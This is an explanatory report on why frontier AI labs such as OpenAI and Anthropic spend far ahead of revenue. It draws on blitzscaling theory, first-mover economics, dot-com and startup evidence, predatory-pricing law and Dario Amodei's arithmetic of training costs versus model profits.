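# Blitzscaling in Frontier AI: Why Labs Spend Ahead of Revenue and What Happens If Demand Lags

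## What blitzscaling is and how an AI lab earns and spends money

Blitzscaling is a business strategy in which a company grows as fast as it can, accepting considerable waste, before it knows whether the growth will be profitable. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn cofounder and an investor at the venture capital firm Greylock, and Chris Yeh, an entrepreneur and writer, described it in a 2018 book with companies like Amazon and Facebook in mind. The label now fits the frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each committed to spend more than $700 billion on computing power ("compute"), most of it in later years. Neither had yet reported quarterly sales as high as $20 billion.

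### Four kinds of growth

Hoffman and Yeh (2019), in *The Blitzscaling Basics*, an article adapted from their book, define the strategy as "prioritizing speed over efficiency in the face of uncertainty". The uncertainty sets blitzscaling apart, since plenty of companies overspend to grow. It is one of four kinds of growth, which differ in whether the company favours efficiency or speed and whether it knows its market.

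| | Favours efficiency | Favours speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain environment** | Classic startup growth | Blitzscaling |
| **Certain environment** | Classic scaleup growth | Fastscaling |

In classic startup growth, a young company spends carefully while it finds out who wants its product. In classic scaleup growth, an established company approves a project only if it expects the return to exceed the cost of capital. A fastscaling company overspends to win share in a market it understands, and banks lend readily for this because they can model the return. A blitzscaling company also overspends to win share, but it cannot model the return. According to Hoffman and Yeh, Google and Facebook went through all four. They began with classic startup growth, blitzscaled until they dominated their markets, then slowed to fastscaling and finally to classic scaleup growth.

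Whether a lab is fastscaling or blitzscaling depends on a judgement about future demand. A lab that signs a ten-year contract for compute is fastscaling if AI sales in year ten are reasonably certain, and blitzscaling if they aren't.

### Conditions, claimed advantage and admitted risks

Hoffman and Yeh argue that when a new technology opens up a market, moving too slowly is a bigger risk than wasting money. They reason that the winner can absorb its waste, and that efficiency does not help a company that loses the market. Before trying the strategy, a company should already have a strong product, a large and clear market and a working channel to its customers. It also needs investors willing to back a gamble, and more capital than fastscaling requires, because it must keep a reserve to recover from its mistakes. In a 2019 talk, summarised in Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup*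 (2019), Hoffman added as rules of thumb that a company with no current or expected competitors should aim for efficiency instead, and that one able to raise capital only on very expensive terms is probably not ready.

Frontier labs pass most of these tests. They have paying customers and several serious rivals, and capital has been plentiful. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. The labs fit less well in how quickly they can correct mistakes. Hoffman and Yeh think companies can survive haste partly because software companies can correct an error within days or weeks, while hardware makers need years. A lab can fix a bad product that quickly, but it can't undo a multi-year compute contract as easily.

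Hoffman and Yeh call the expected reward of blitzscaling first-scaler advantage, the lasting edge that goes to the first company to reach large scale, which may not be the first to enter the market. The advantage comes from a feedback loop. Once a company looks like the leader, skilled people want to work there and investors are more confident in it. Better staff and more capital help it improve its products and grow faster, which attracts still more staff and capital. Their main example compares two social networks, Twitter, whose market value peaked at nearly $37 billion, and Tumblr, which sold itself to Yahoo for about $1 billion. They credit the gap largely to Twitter's access to Silicon Valley executives who had managed rapid growth before, but grant that luck may have played a part. One pair of companies cannot settle whether the advantage exists, and Hoffman, a venture capitalist,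 makes money from companies that grow this way.

They acknowledge that a blitzscaling company risks a bigger and more public failure than a cautious one, and that even a company that has reached scale first can lose everything by taking on more risk than it can handle. Oracle, the database company, nearly went bankrupt after it focused so heavily on sales in the late 1980s and early 1990s that its technology and finances fell behind. Hackford (2019), in *Blitzscaling*, describes a 2018 event where Hoffman warned that fresh capital can produce "fake" growth and urged companies to track where the money goes. Hoffman also sets an ethical limit, saying that a company should not take risks that could seriously harm individuals or break a system that society depends on, such as payments.

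### What a frontier lab sells

As of December 2026, the leading AI labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google. Amazon also builds models. Google and Amazon fund their AI work from much larger businesses, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances show more clearly what a lab earns and spends.

A lab's work has two costly stages. In training, it runs huge amounts of data through specialised chips to build a model, and it pays for this before it has sold anything. In inference, it runs the finished model for users, and every request uses chip time. The cost of inference makes a lab different from the software companies on which Hoffman and Yeh based their theory, because supplying a conventional program to one more customer costs almost nothing.

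AI labs earn money in three ways. Individuals and companies buy subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and businesses connect their own software to a model and pay per token, the small unit of text in which labs measure usage. OpenAI has also shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026, and by August this business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Anthropic sells no advertising. Nearly half of its revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Those companies also rent Anthropic much of its compute and compete with it for users.

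### Seven measures, and how far apart they can be

Suppose an AI lab sells $100 of service in a year, which is its revenue. Running the models for those customers costs $40, leaving $60, a gross margin of 60%. The lab spends another $90 on training the next model, salaries and marketing, so it has an operating loss of $30. It has also borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Its share price has since risen, making the notes worth $200 more, and the lab records that increase as a loss. Its net loss is therefore $230.

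The lab's cash burn is calculated differently. Of the $90, the lab paid $20 to staff in shares, which used no cash. It also spent another $25 on chips, whose cost will enter the operating figures only gradually as the chips wear out. Its cash burn is $35. The lab has also signed a contract to rent $1,000 of compute over the next decade, which will not affect revenue, losses or cash burn until the provider starts delivering and billing.

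The real figures vary just as widely. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue and recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion, which Nolan ranks among the largest half-year losses any company has reported. Its operating loss was only $693 million. The revaluation of convertible notes made up $72.4 billion of the difference, and other items outside day-to-day operations made up the remaining $7 billion to $8 billion. The notes had become more expensive because investors thought the company was worth more, so its higher valuation increased the reported loss. Over the same six months, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, but that figure leaves out spending on equipment, which cash burn includes.

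An "adjusted" operating loss leaves out some expenses, so it can be much smaller than the full loss. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports, from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, that OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That figure excludes pay in shares. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial report that also draws on the Journal, puts that pay at $2.6 billion, which makes the full operating loss about $13.5 billion. Adjustment can also turn a loss into a profit. For the same quarter, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million but an adjusted operating margin of plus 15%. Its adjusted figures leave out share pay and non-cash charitable contributions, and it had just booked $2.0 billion of charges for a scheme that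 matches donations.

Compute commitments are far larger than all of these numbers. Anthropic's came to about $895.4 billion by early November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. OpenAI's come to about $750 billion by the end of the decade, or nearly 19 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. The labs can pay for these commitments only if they grow a great deal or keep raising money.

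The evidence for Anthropic is better than the evidence for OpenAI. Anthropic's numbers come from a prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator, although auditors have not yet checked the third-quarter numbers. OpenAI is still private, and its numbers reach the public through investors and anonymous sources.

### Run rate, and the argument over $20 billion

The remaining measure, and the one labs quote most, is run rate, or annualised revenue, which scales up sales from a recent period to twelve months. The period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*), and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own run rate. Landymore describes the method as active subscriptions plus a year's usage projected from recent data. The projection is the less reliable part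 because customers who pay by use can cut back at any time.

A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its actual sales. OpenAI's third-quarter sales were $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, but it told investors that its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. The figures are consistent because the run rate rose during the quarter. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had said that it grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September, which implies that it started at about $29 billion. The midpoint between $29 billion and $50 billion is a little under $40 billion a year, or about $10 billion a quarter. A run rate measures only the current pace of sales, and OpenAI's was no higher at the end of November than at the end of September.

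In autumn 2026, news outlets reported conflicting figures for OpenAI's run rate. On 29 September, Axios reported that it was close to $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). On 8 October, the Financial Times put it at nearly $50 billion, citing documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. Mills published what amounted to a correction the same day, and *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the gap to how the two labs count sales through partners.

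When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the share it receives. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Suppose the provider keeps $20 and the lab spends $40 on running the model. The lab earns $40 either way, but it shows $100 of revenue and a 40% margin under Anthropic's method, and $80 of revenue and a 50% margin under OpenAI's.

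It is less clear who produced the $70 billion figure. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, compares the accounts. The Financial Times attributed the figure to investors who were trying to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, and a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. Reuters, however, reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. The Information traced it to a single investor's estimate, made after Friar's remark about 70% growth. That account is roughly consistent with the run rate above $40 billion that news outlets had reported in August, since 70% growth from $40 billion gives $68 billion. The reported run rate still included income from Microsoft's resale of OpenAI models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

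All the accounts put OpenAI at about $50 billion by its own method, and its third-quarter revenue supports that figure. The $70 billion is at best an estimate of what OpenAI would report if it counted revenue the way Anthropic does. Bloomberg reported a separate $70 billion figure on 9 October, which was OpenAI's forecast of its run rate at the end of the year. If the estimate is roughly right, the two labs' revenues are closer than their headline numbers. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by the same 40% would bring it to about $14 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion.

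## When spending ahead of revenue pays: the theory of capturing a market and the evidence for it

The size of Anthropic's quarterly revenue lead over OpenAI, $7 billion or $3 billion, matters mostly if early leads last. Hoffman's first-scaler advantage assumes that they do. Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist, said in 2013 that the top company in a technology market generally takes about 90% of the profits and the runner-up about 10%, which leaves nothing for anyone else, as quoted in Financial Advisor's *Tech Fuels the Winner-Take-All Economy*. If he is right, a company can justify spending almost any sum to finish first.

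Economists have studied the question for decades, mostly with ordinary products, and their answer has more conditions. A lead is worth paying for only if customers won today make the company more profitable later, which can happen through four mechanisms.

### What can make an early lead last

A product, such as a messaging service, has network effects if each user gets more out of it as other people join. In a marketplace, buyers and sellers attract each other, so an empty marketplace attracts neither. A company can solve this problem by paying one or both groups to join early, and it can stop paying once enough people have joined. How long the advantage lasts depends on whether people stick to one network. If riders and drivers both use two taxi apps, which economists call multi-homing, the larger network has little hold over either group.

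Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time or quality by moving to a rival. An office that changes its accounting software, for example, has to move its records and retrain its staff. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe the usual result as a bargain followed by a rip-off, in which sellers compete hard for customers who have not yet chosen, then charge them more once leaving is hard. An early share is therefore valuable, but it also gives the leader a reason to keep prices high for everyone, which lets the next entrant win new customers.

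The third mechanism is experience. In many industries the cost of making one unit falls by a steady percentage each time total past output doubles. On a "70% learning curve", a product that costs $100 after the first million units costs $70 after two million and $49 after four million. A company that has made four million units can therefore profit at a price that would lose money for a rival that has made one million. Selling below its current cost can also make sense, because each sale lowers its future costs. Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan modelled two such companies in 1994 and found that the leader is often, though not always, more likely to win the next sale. The advantage shrinks if rivals can copy what the leader has learned. *Getting Big Too Fast* (Sterman, Henderson and colleagues, 2007) names synthetic fibres, chemicals and disposable diapers as industries where aggressive companies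 seem to have gained a durable edge this way.

Finally, a company can spread a fixed cost over more sales. If a product costs $100 million to develop, that comes to $100 a customer with one million customers and $10 with ten million. The economist John Sutton added that companies choose how large some of these costs are. Where buyers respond to advertising or research, companies spend more on both as the market grows, so a bigger market may not have room for more companies. However, this cost advantage depends on a company's current size rather than how early it started, so a latecomer with enough capital can reach the same scale.

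Many new industries end up with few companies. Beraja and Buera (2026) describe a common life cycle in which many firms enter, most leave in a shakeout and the survivors divide the market, as happened with cars, televisions and penicillin. That pattern alone does not show that heavy early spending paid off, since the survivors may have had better products or lower costs from the start.

### How much a customer is worth

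Suppose a company spends a subsidy S to win a customer, through a low price, a free trial or advertising. The customer then brings in a margin of m a year, which the company receives at the end of each year. After each year the customer stays for another with probability r. The company discounts future money at a rate d, which reflects what its investors could earn elsewhere. The customer's value today is the sum of the expected margins:

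value = m/(1+d) + r·m/(1+d)² + r²·m/(1+d)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by r/(1+d), so the series is geometric and sums to m/(1+d−r). The subsidy pays off if S is less than this sum.

At an annual margin of $100 and a discount rate of 10%, a customer with a 90% chance of staying each year is worth $100/0.20, or $500. At 50% retention, the customer is worth $100/0.60, or $167. A $300 subsidy therefore earns $200 in the first case and loses $133 in the second, and it breaks even at a retention rate of about 77%. The company has to pay the subsidy before it knows the retention rate.

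The cost of capital matters nearly as much. If investors want 20% a year, the loyal customer is worth $333 instead of $500. At 30%, the customer is worth only $250, so the $300 subsidy loses money even with 90% retention. This supports Hoffman's warning against blitzscaling on expensive capital.

In the formula, switching costs and network effects raise retention. Experience and scale lower the cost of serving each customer, which raises the margin unless competition forces the company to pass the saving on. Where there are network effects or a learning curve, a new customer also makes the company's other customers more valuable, so a subsidy above m/(1+d−r) can still pay. But each additional customer can cost more than the subsidy, because a company usually can't tell who would have bought anyway. If half the people who take a $300 subsidy would have come without it, each additional customer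 costs $600.

### When every company subsidises

Now suppose two companies want the same customer, who is worth $500 to either of them. If one offers a $300 subsidy, the other gains by offering $310, and they have reason to keep outbidding each other until the subsidy reaches $500. The winner then makes nothing, and the customer gets the whole gain. But if the customer is worth $600 to one company, because its costs are lower or its customers stay longer, that company can win with a little over $500 and keep almost $100. In a subsidy race, then, a company earns roughly the difference between what a customer is worth to it and to its nearest rival.

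Spending that the loser can't get back makes the race worse. Suppose both companies spend $300 per contested customer on advertising and extra capacity, and one wins. The winner comes out $200 ahead and the loser $300 behind, for a combined loss of $100.

This is hard to reconcile with Hoffman's view of blitzscaling as a response to competition, which he repeated to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, in *Reid Hoffman on Blitzscaling* (2019). Competition is a good reason to hurry if the winner will keep the market, but it also leads rivals to bid away the reward for winning.

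*Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) describes how the electric scooter company Bird tried to capture a market with low prices. Bird put out its first rental scooters in Santa Monica in September 2017 and reached 120 cities within fourteen months of its founding. It charged $1 to unlock a scooter and 10 to 15 cents a minute, and it put out large numbers of scooters so that one would always be close by. In February 2018 Lime, which Andreessen's own firm backed, began renting scooters at an even lower price. Three other startups also entered the market, followed by Uber and Lyft. Riders have little reason to walk past one company's scooter to reach another's, so cheap rides won Bird almost no loyalty. Bird lost $212 million in 2018, and in 2019 it more than doubled its price to 39 cents a minute. Wansley and Weinstein conclude that Bird never drove out its main competitors and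 that its investors had mostly paid for a period of cheap rides.

### A simulation of getting big too fast

Sterman, Henderson and their co-authors studied how the "get big fast" strategy performs when companies need time to add capacity. They built a computer model of two identical companies selling a new product, each with a 70% learning curve, using numbers typical of consumer electronics such as camcorders. Demand spreads by word of mouth among 60 million households, peaks when most of those who want the product have it, then drops to the level of replacement purchases. Sales peak after about 20 years in the slow version of the market and after about six in the fast version.

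Each company follows one of two strategies. An aggressive company cuts prices and builds capacity for at least 80% of the market. A cautious one aims for half, and gives up some of that if it fears overcapacity. Both forecast demand by assuming that recent growth will continue. The table gives each company's total profit over 40 years, in billions of dollars of present value.

| Market growth | Capacity | Both cautious (each) | Aggressive company / cautious rival | Both aggressive (each) |
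|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Instant | 3.8 | 5.1 / 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Slow | One-year lag | 3.5 | 4.8 / 0.9 | −7.0 |
| Medium | Instant | 5.7 | 7.3 / 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Medium | One-year lag | 4.4 | 5.2 / 1.0 | −11.1 |
| Fast | Instant | 7.6 | 9.4 / 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Fast | One-year lag | 1.9 | −1.7 / 0.2 | −19.7 |

If companies can adjust capacity instantly, each does better by being aggressive whatever its rival does, and faster growth makes aggression more attractive. But when both are aggressive, each earns less than if both had held back, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

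When companies take an average of one year to adjust capacity, an aggressive company still beats a cautious rival in slow and medium markets, but two aggressive companies both lose heavily. Sterman and colleagues describe the slow market as another prisoner's dilemma. Their figures look more like a game of chicken, because a company facing an aggressive rival earns $0.9 billion by backing down and loses $7 billion by fighting. In chicken, a company gains the advantage by convincing its rival that it won't back down. In the fast market, caution is the better choice against either kind of rival.

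The aggressive company does get the cost advantage it wanted. By the end of the fast simulation, its unit costs are 57% below its rival's, a wider gap than when capacity can be added instantly. But it loses money because it built for growth that stopped. When sales peak, shortly before the sixth year, it is using less than half its capacity. It must keep paying for the idle capacity, and the glut also pushes prices down.

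Halving the lag to six months raises the growth rate at which aggression stops paying by nearly half. Sterman and colleagues also say that a steeper learning curve makes aggression riskier, because prices fall faster and the peak comes sooner. That claim is shaky because, in the sensitivity results they list, the critical growth rate is the same whether costs fall by 20% or 30% with each doubling of output, and it is higher, which favours aggression, when costs fall by 50%.

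Some of the model's assumptions hurt the aggressive company. It can't reuse spare capacity for a follow-on product, and the pool of potential customers never grows. Others help it: nobody goes bankrupt, nothing a company learns leaks to its rival, and each company knows the other's building plans within three months. The result depends most on the assumption that managers extrapolate, which has some experimental support. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Sterman and Mark Paich, people managing a simulated product kept failing to foresee the sales peak, even after a good deal of practice. The paper's real example is JDS Uniphase, which made fibre-optic equipment, had few serious rivals and expanded hard in the late 1990s. After demand collapsed, it cut 81% of its workforce, lost roughly $60 billion between 2001 and 2003, and its share price fell 99%. A simulation and one company show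 how the strategy can go wrong, but they are too little evidence to estimate how often it does.

### What happened to companies that tried it

The dot-com boom supplies a larger sample. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2007), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, tracked internet startups that had sent business plans to a single venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002, following them to 2004. The sample includes companies that never raised money, so it avoids the common bias toward famous ones. Close to half survived five years, compared with about two-thirds of new manufacturers, but that rate was as good as or better than those of other industries in their first shakeout. Companies with venture capital or other private investment were neither more nor less likely to survive than companies without it, and the amount they raised made no difference.

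That result is odd, because venture capitalists pick the startups they think are best, advise them and give them cash to live on. Goldfarb and colleagues infer that something cancelled out these benefits, and they blame the "get big fast" strategy that came with the money. But they base this on a missing correlation, and survival is a poor measure of what venture capitalists want, since they hope for one or two enormous successes and expect most of their other investments to fail. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite a study by Robert Hendershott, which found that a dollar of venture money put into dot-com companies between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Nearly all of that gain came from a handful of investments made in 1995 to 1997. Neither study shows that getting big fast was right for most of the companies that tried it, though it may have been right for a few.

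Goldfarb and colleagues use a model of herding to explain why so many investors backed the same strategy. Each venture capitalist has a private hint about whether a startup suits a large, fast launch or a small one, and can also see what other venture capitalists are funding. After several large bets in a row, the evidence from others' choices outweighs the private hint, and the next investor makes a large bet regardless. Later bets then add no new information, because everyone is copying. The herding can continue until results come in, which took years for dot-com retailers. After the Christmas season of 1998, the press judged online shops by their customers and sales, and hardly anyone asked about profit until after Christmas 1999.

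The boom ended abruptly for a related reason. In the model, investors in venture capital funds see that projects have failed but can't see that the venture capitalists have already switched to smaller bets. They also know that a venture capitalist shares in the gains and bears none of the losses. So they withdraw altogether, and even sound startups lose funding. *From Investor Fantasy to Regulatory Nightmare*, a law article on the same crash, likewise traces the boom to a misunderstanding of network economics.

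Herding also weakens one of Hoffman's tests. Marinova (2018) asked him in *Hey Reid Hoffman, What Is Blitzscaling?* how a company can tell successful blitzscaling from merely burning cash. He said to watch the long-run profit per customer and the rate at which customers leave, but that the simplest measure was whether the company could raise capital or earn revenue to fund its growth. If investors are copying one another, raising a large sum is weak evidence that the business is sound. Hoffman admitted that "you only fully know once you get close to the destination".

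Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, tested the timing of growth on a much larger sample, using 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010. They dated the start of scaling from each startup's first job advertisement for a manager or a salesperson. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, startups that began scaling within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail and no more likely to go public or be acquired. The average startup waited about four years to begin scaling.

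According to Lee and Kim, scaling early reduces the risk that others will copy a company's idea but increases the risk of committing to an idea the company has barely tested. Early scalers ran fewer A/B tests, in which a company shows different customers different versions of a product and compares the results. Lee and Kim told the Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup?* that, surprisingly, the link between early scaling and failure was especially strong for platform companies, which connect groups of users and should gain most from network effects.

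These are correlations. Founders who hire salespeople in their first year may differ from patient founders in other ways, such as overconfidence, that could cause the failures. Hoffman could also reply that he tells companies to find a strong product first, so a startup that scales after six months has not followed his advice. But he blurred that point when he told Marinova that a blitzscaling company launches while it is still working on its business plan. Lee advises going slowly unless a founder wants to ride a trend and sell quickly, or a company can gain an advantage only by monopolising its market. He doubts that many businesses fit the second exception.

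### Who gains when the subsidy never pays back

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher and investor, made the best-known criticism of blitzscaling in a 2019 essay for the news site Quartz. He attributed its reputation as a recipe for success largely to survivorship bias, since its advocates study the few winners and forget the companies that did the same things and failed. He also objected that heavy funding lets investors choose a market's winner before customers can. The dot-com and job-posting studies address his first objection because they included failed companies, and neither found that the fast growers did better. His second objection raises a legal question.

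Selling below cost to drive out rivals and then raising prices is predatory pricing, which is illegal in the United States. From the 1950s, economists of the Chicago School argued that hardly anyone would try it. John McGee pointed out in 1958 that a predator with 75% of the market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so at equal costs it also loses three times as much. The rivals can shut down for a while and come back when prices rise, and if they don't, new ones will appear. Courts gradually accepted this argument. In its 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, the Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff must prove that the defendant's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs and that it had a reasonable prospect, or a dangerous probability, of recouping the losses later. The reasoning behind this recoupment test is that consumers benefit from a price war that never leads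 to higher prices. Plaintiffs have found the test almost impossible to pass.

Law professors Wansley and Weinstein think the test misses a newer version of the strategy, which they call venture predation. Venture capitalists give a startup cash, the startup sells below cost until it dominates its market, and the investors and founders then sell their shares to people who expect monopoly profits. The early backers can profit even if the company never recoups its losses, as long as they find a buyer who believes that it will. Norback, Persson and Tag (2025) make a related point about incentives in *Risky Business*, where the venture firm sets the pace of a startup's growth with a sale or a stock market listing in view.

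The formula from earlier shows how this can work. Suppose a company spends $300 million to win a million customers. If half of the customers leave each year, the whole group is worth $167 million, and the company has lost $133 million. But if buyers of its shares believe that 90% will stay each year, they will pay $500 million. The early investors then make $200 million on a subsidy that lost money, and the later ones lose $333 million. Real cases are messier, but the incentive exists. Wansley and Weinstein report that one early backer of Uber made about $5.8 billion, years before Uber's first operating profit. Bird's founder sold $44 million of his shares in June 2018, while venture capitalists were still rushing to buy.

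One of the three objections Wansley and Weinstein answer is that later investors would have to be fools. They reply that such companies' failures look inevitable only in hindsight, and that a small chance of a monopoly can be worth a high price. This is fair, but if the buyers have priced that chance correctly, nobody has tricked them, and the early investors have simply sold a gamble. The scheme needs buyers who know less than the sellers, which is why they stress that private companies don't have to publish their accounts.

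A more serious objection is that startups often sell below cost for good reasons, such as testing a product or getting the first users onto a platform. Wansley and Weinstein agree, but say that predators aim their low prices at particular rivals and keep them low for years. They admit there is "no easy way to draw the line". Another objection is that other investors could fund the same scheme. Wansley and Weinstein answer that venture capitalists suit it best, because they are used to large losses and need their companies to grow quickly before a fund's life runs out.

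Wansley and Weinstein would prefer courts to drop the recoupment test. Failing that, they would let a plaintiff pass it by proving that investors bought shares believing the company would recoup its losses. That would usually be easy to prove, since people who buy shares in a loss-making company nearly always expect it to become profitable. Nearly every case would then depend on telling predatory prices from promotional ones, which is the hardest distinction to draw. The Chicago School's old worry applies here, that companies will hesitate to cut prices at all if judges draw it badly. Wansley and Weinstein concede that when a predator fails to dominate, as Bird did, consumers have not suffered any harm that antitrust law recognises. Their case for intervening then rests on wider harms, above all the loss of venture capital that could have funded new technology.

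*Predatory Pricing* (2018), a response in the Yale Law Journal to an article by Scott Hemphill and Philip Weiser, argues instead that the greatest danger from a monopolist comes from prices that stay above its costs, which the *Brooke Group* test doesn't cover. Hemphill and Weiser had pointed out that the Supreme Court adopted both halves of the test without hearing either side argue against them.

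Wansley and Weinstein also suggest a remedy outside the courts: requiring large private companies to disclose basic financial information. Analysts could then see whether low prices came from low costs or from investors' money, and rivals would find it easier to borrow and stay in business. Their evidence is WeWork, an office-rental company that grew on subsidised rents. Investors got their first proper look at its losses when it filed a prospectus for a stock market listing in 2019, and the listing soon collapsed.

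## Why a lab can lose money while its models make money

WeWork lost money because it rented out offices for less than they cost. An AI lab's losses are harder to interpret, because much of its spending in any year goes on models it has not yet begun to sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that a lab can therefore report a large loss while every model it sells makes a profit. He stressed that the numbers he used were invented and did not describe Anthropic. He also had an interest in making losses look harmless, since Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors that month, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

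### Amodei's arithmetic

In Amodei's example, a lab spends $1 billion training a model. The next year, customers pay $4 billion to use the model, and running it costs $1 billion, so it has made $2 billion after its training cost. But in that second year the lab also spends $10 billion training the next model. It takes in $4 billion, spends $11 billion and loses $7 billion, even though the first model is profitable.

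The rule behind the example is simple. Let T be the cost of training the model now on sale. Let k be the number of times over that the model earns back T after running costs, and let g be the number of times larger the next training bill is. Leaving aside other costs, the lab's result for the year is

result = k·T − g·T = (k − g)·T

In the example, k is 3 and g is 10, so the lab loses $7 billion. A model makes money if k is above 1, but the lab makes money only if k is above g. Here the lab avoids a loss if its training bill no more than triples. Amodei told Patel that the industry's compute was growing about threefold a year, and a lab whose training bill grew at that pace would break even. Most of the loss in his example comes from the assumed tenfold increase.

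The table continues the example for two more years, in billions of dollars. The lab raises its training bill tenfold twice, then holds it steady.

| Year | Last model's earnings after running costs | Spending on the next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −70 |
| 4 | 300 | 100 | +200 |

Investors in a loss-making lab are waiting for year 4, and its results depend almost entirely on the last big model. If the $100 billion model earns only $50 billion after running costs, perhaps because most customers are happy with the previous one, it loses $50 billion. The two earlier models made profits of $2 billion and $20 billion, so the three together lose $28 billion. When training bills grow tenfold, each model costs about nine times as much as all the earlier ones combined, so a record of profitable models is weak evidence that the whole series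 will be profitable. The aggressive companies in Sterman and colleagues' simulation failed in a similar way, because they built for growth that then stopped.

### How long a model earns

A model's profit also depends on how long customers will pay for it. The model in Amodei's example earns $3 billion a year after running costs, or $250 million a month, so it takes four months to recover its $1 billion training bill. If customers switch to a rival's better model after two months, the lab recovers only half of that bill. The lab makes the example's $2 billion profit if the model sells for a full year.

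Earnings are more likely to fade than to stop suddenly. If they fall by a fraction f each month, they form a geometric series, as in the calculation of a customer's value, and their total is the first month's earnings divided by f. A 10% monthly decline gives $250 million/0.10, or $2.5 billion. A 25% decline gives $1 billion, which only just covers the cost of training the model.

Labs have reason to worry that a model's revenue will fall quickly. According to Sacra, companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work between them when a new release changes which model is better at a task. A lab's own releases also reduce what it can charge. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that lower prices on new model versions and contract discounts together reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second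 and third quarters of 2026.

It is also hard to say what counts as one model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one training run supports two products. Research for one model helps with the next, and a lab can make a model look more profitable by assigning more of the research cost to its successor. Company accounts do not separate costs by model, so outsiders can only estimate what each one earned.

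### Whether training is an investment or a running cost

Patel accepted the arithmetic but questioned what it meant. He said a lab that stopped training would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. On this view, training the next model is part of the recurring cost of keeping existing customers.

Both views can be partly right, because a lab can spend on training both to keep up and to grow. Suppose the lab in Amodei's example could keep its customers by spending $2 billion on its next model. The other $8 billion would then be an investment in growth, and the underlying business would make $1 billion a year. But if its rivals are all spending $10 billion, the lab may need to spend the full $10 billion just to keep up. The whole bill would then be a running cost, and the underlying result would be a $7 billion loss. US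 accounting rules require companies to charge research against profit when they spend the money, so a lab's published operating loss counts all of it as a running cost.

Amodei replies that training bills must eventually level off, because he thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, far below the threefold annual growth in compute. In the formula, g then falls towards 1, and a lab that still earns back three times its training bill would make a large profit.

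He also expects labs to limit the share of compute they spend on training. In another invented example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for training. The other half serves customers who pay $150 billion, so the lab makes $50 billion. Before staff and other costs, a lab makes money if the share of its compute that goes to training is smaller than its gross margin on serving customers. In this example the share is 50% and the margin is 67%. In general, if C is the compute bill, s the training share and m the gross margin, revenue is (1−s)·C/(1−m), which exceeds C only if s is smaller than m.

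Patel asked why a lab that believed in fast progress would stop at 50%. Amodei answered that a model improves roughly with the logarithm of the compute spent on it. Raising the training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion therefore brings only about 15% of the improvement that a tenfold increase would. He thinks the lab might get more from spending the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

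This answer covers how good the model is, but not how much the lab earns from it. If customers switch to whichever model is slightly better, a small improvement can be worth a lot, so each lab has reason to outspend the others. This would resemble the subsidy race in the previous section, where rivals' spending uses up the reward for winning.

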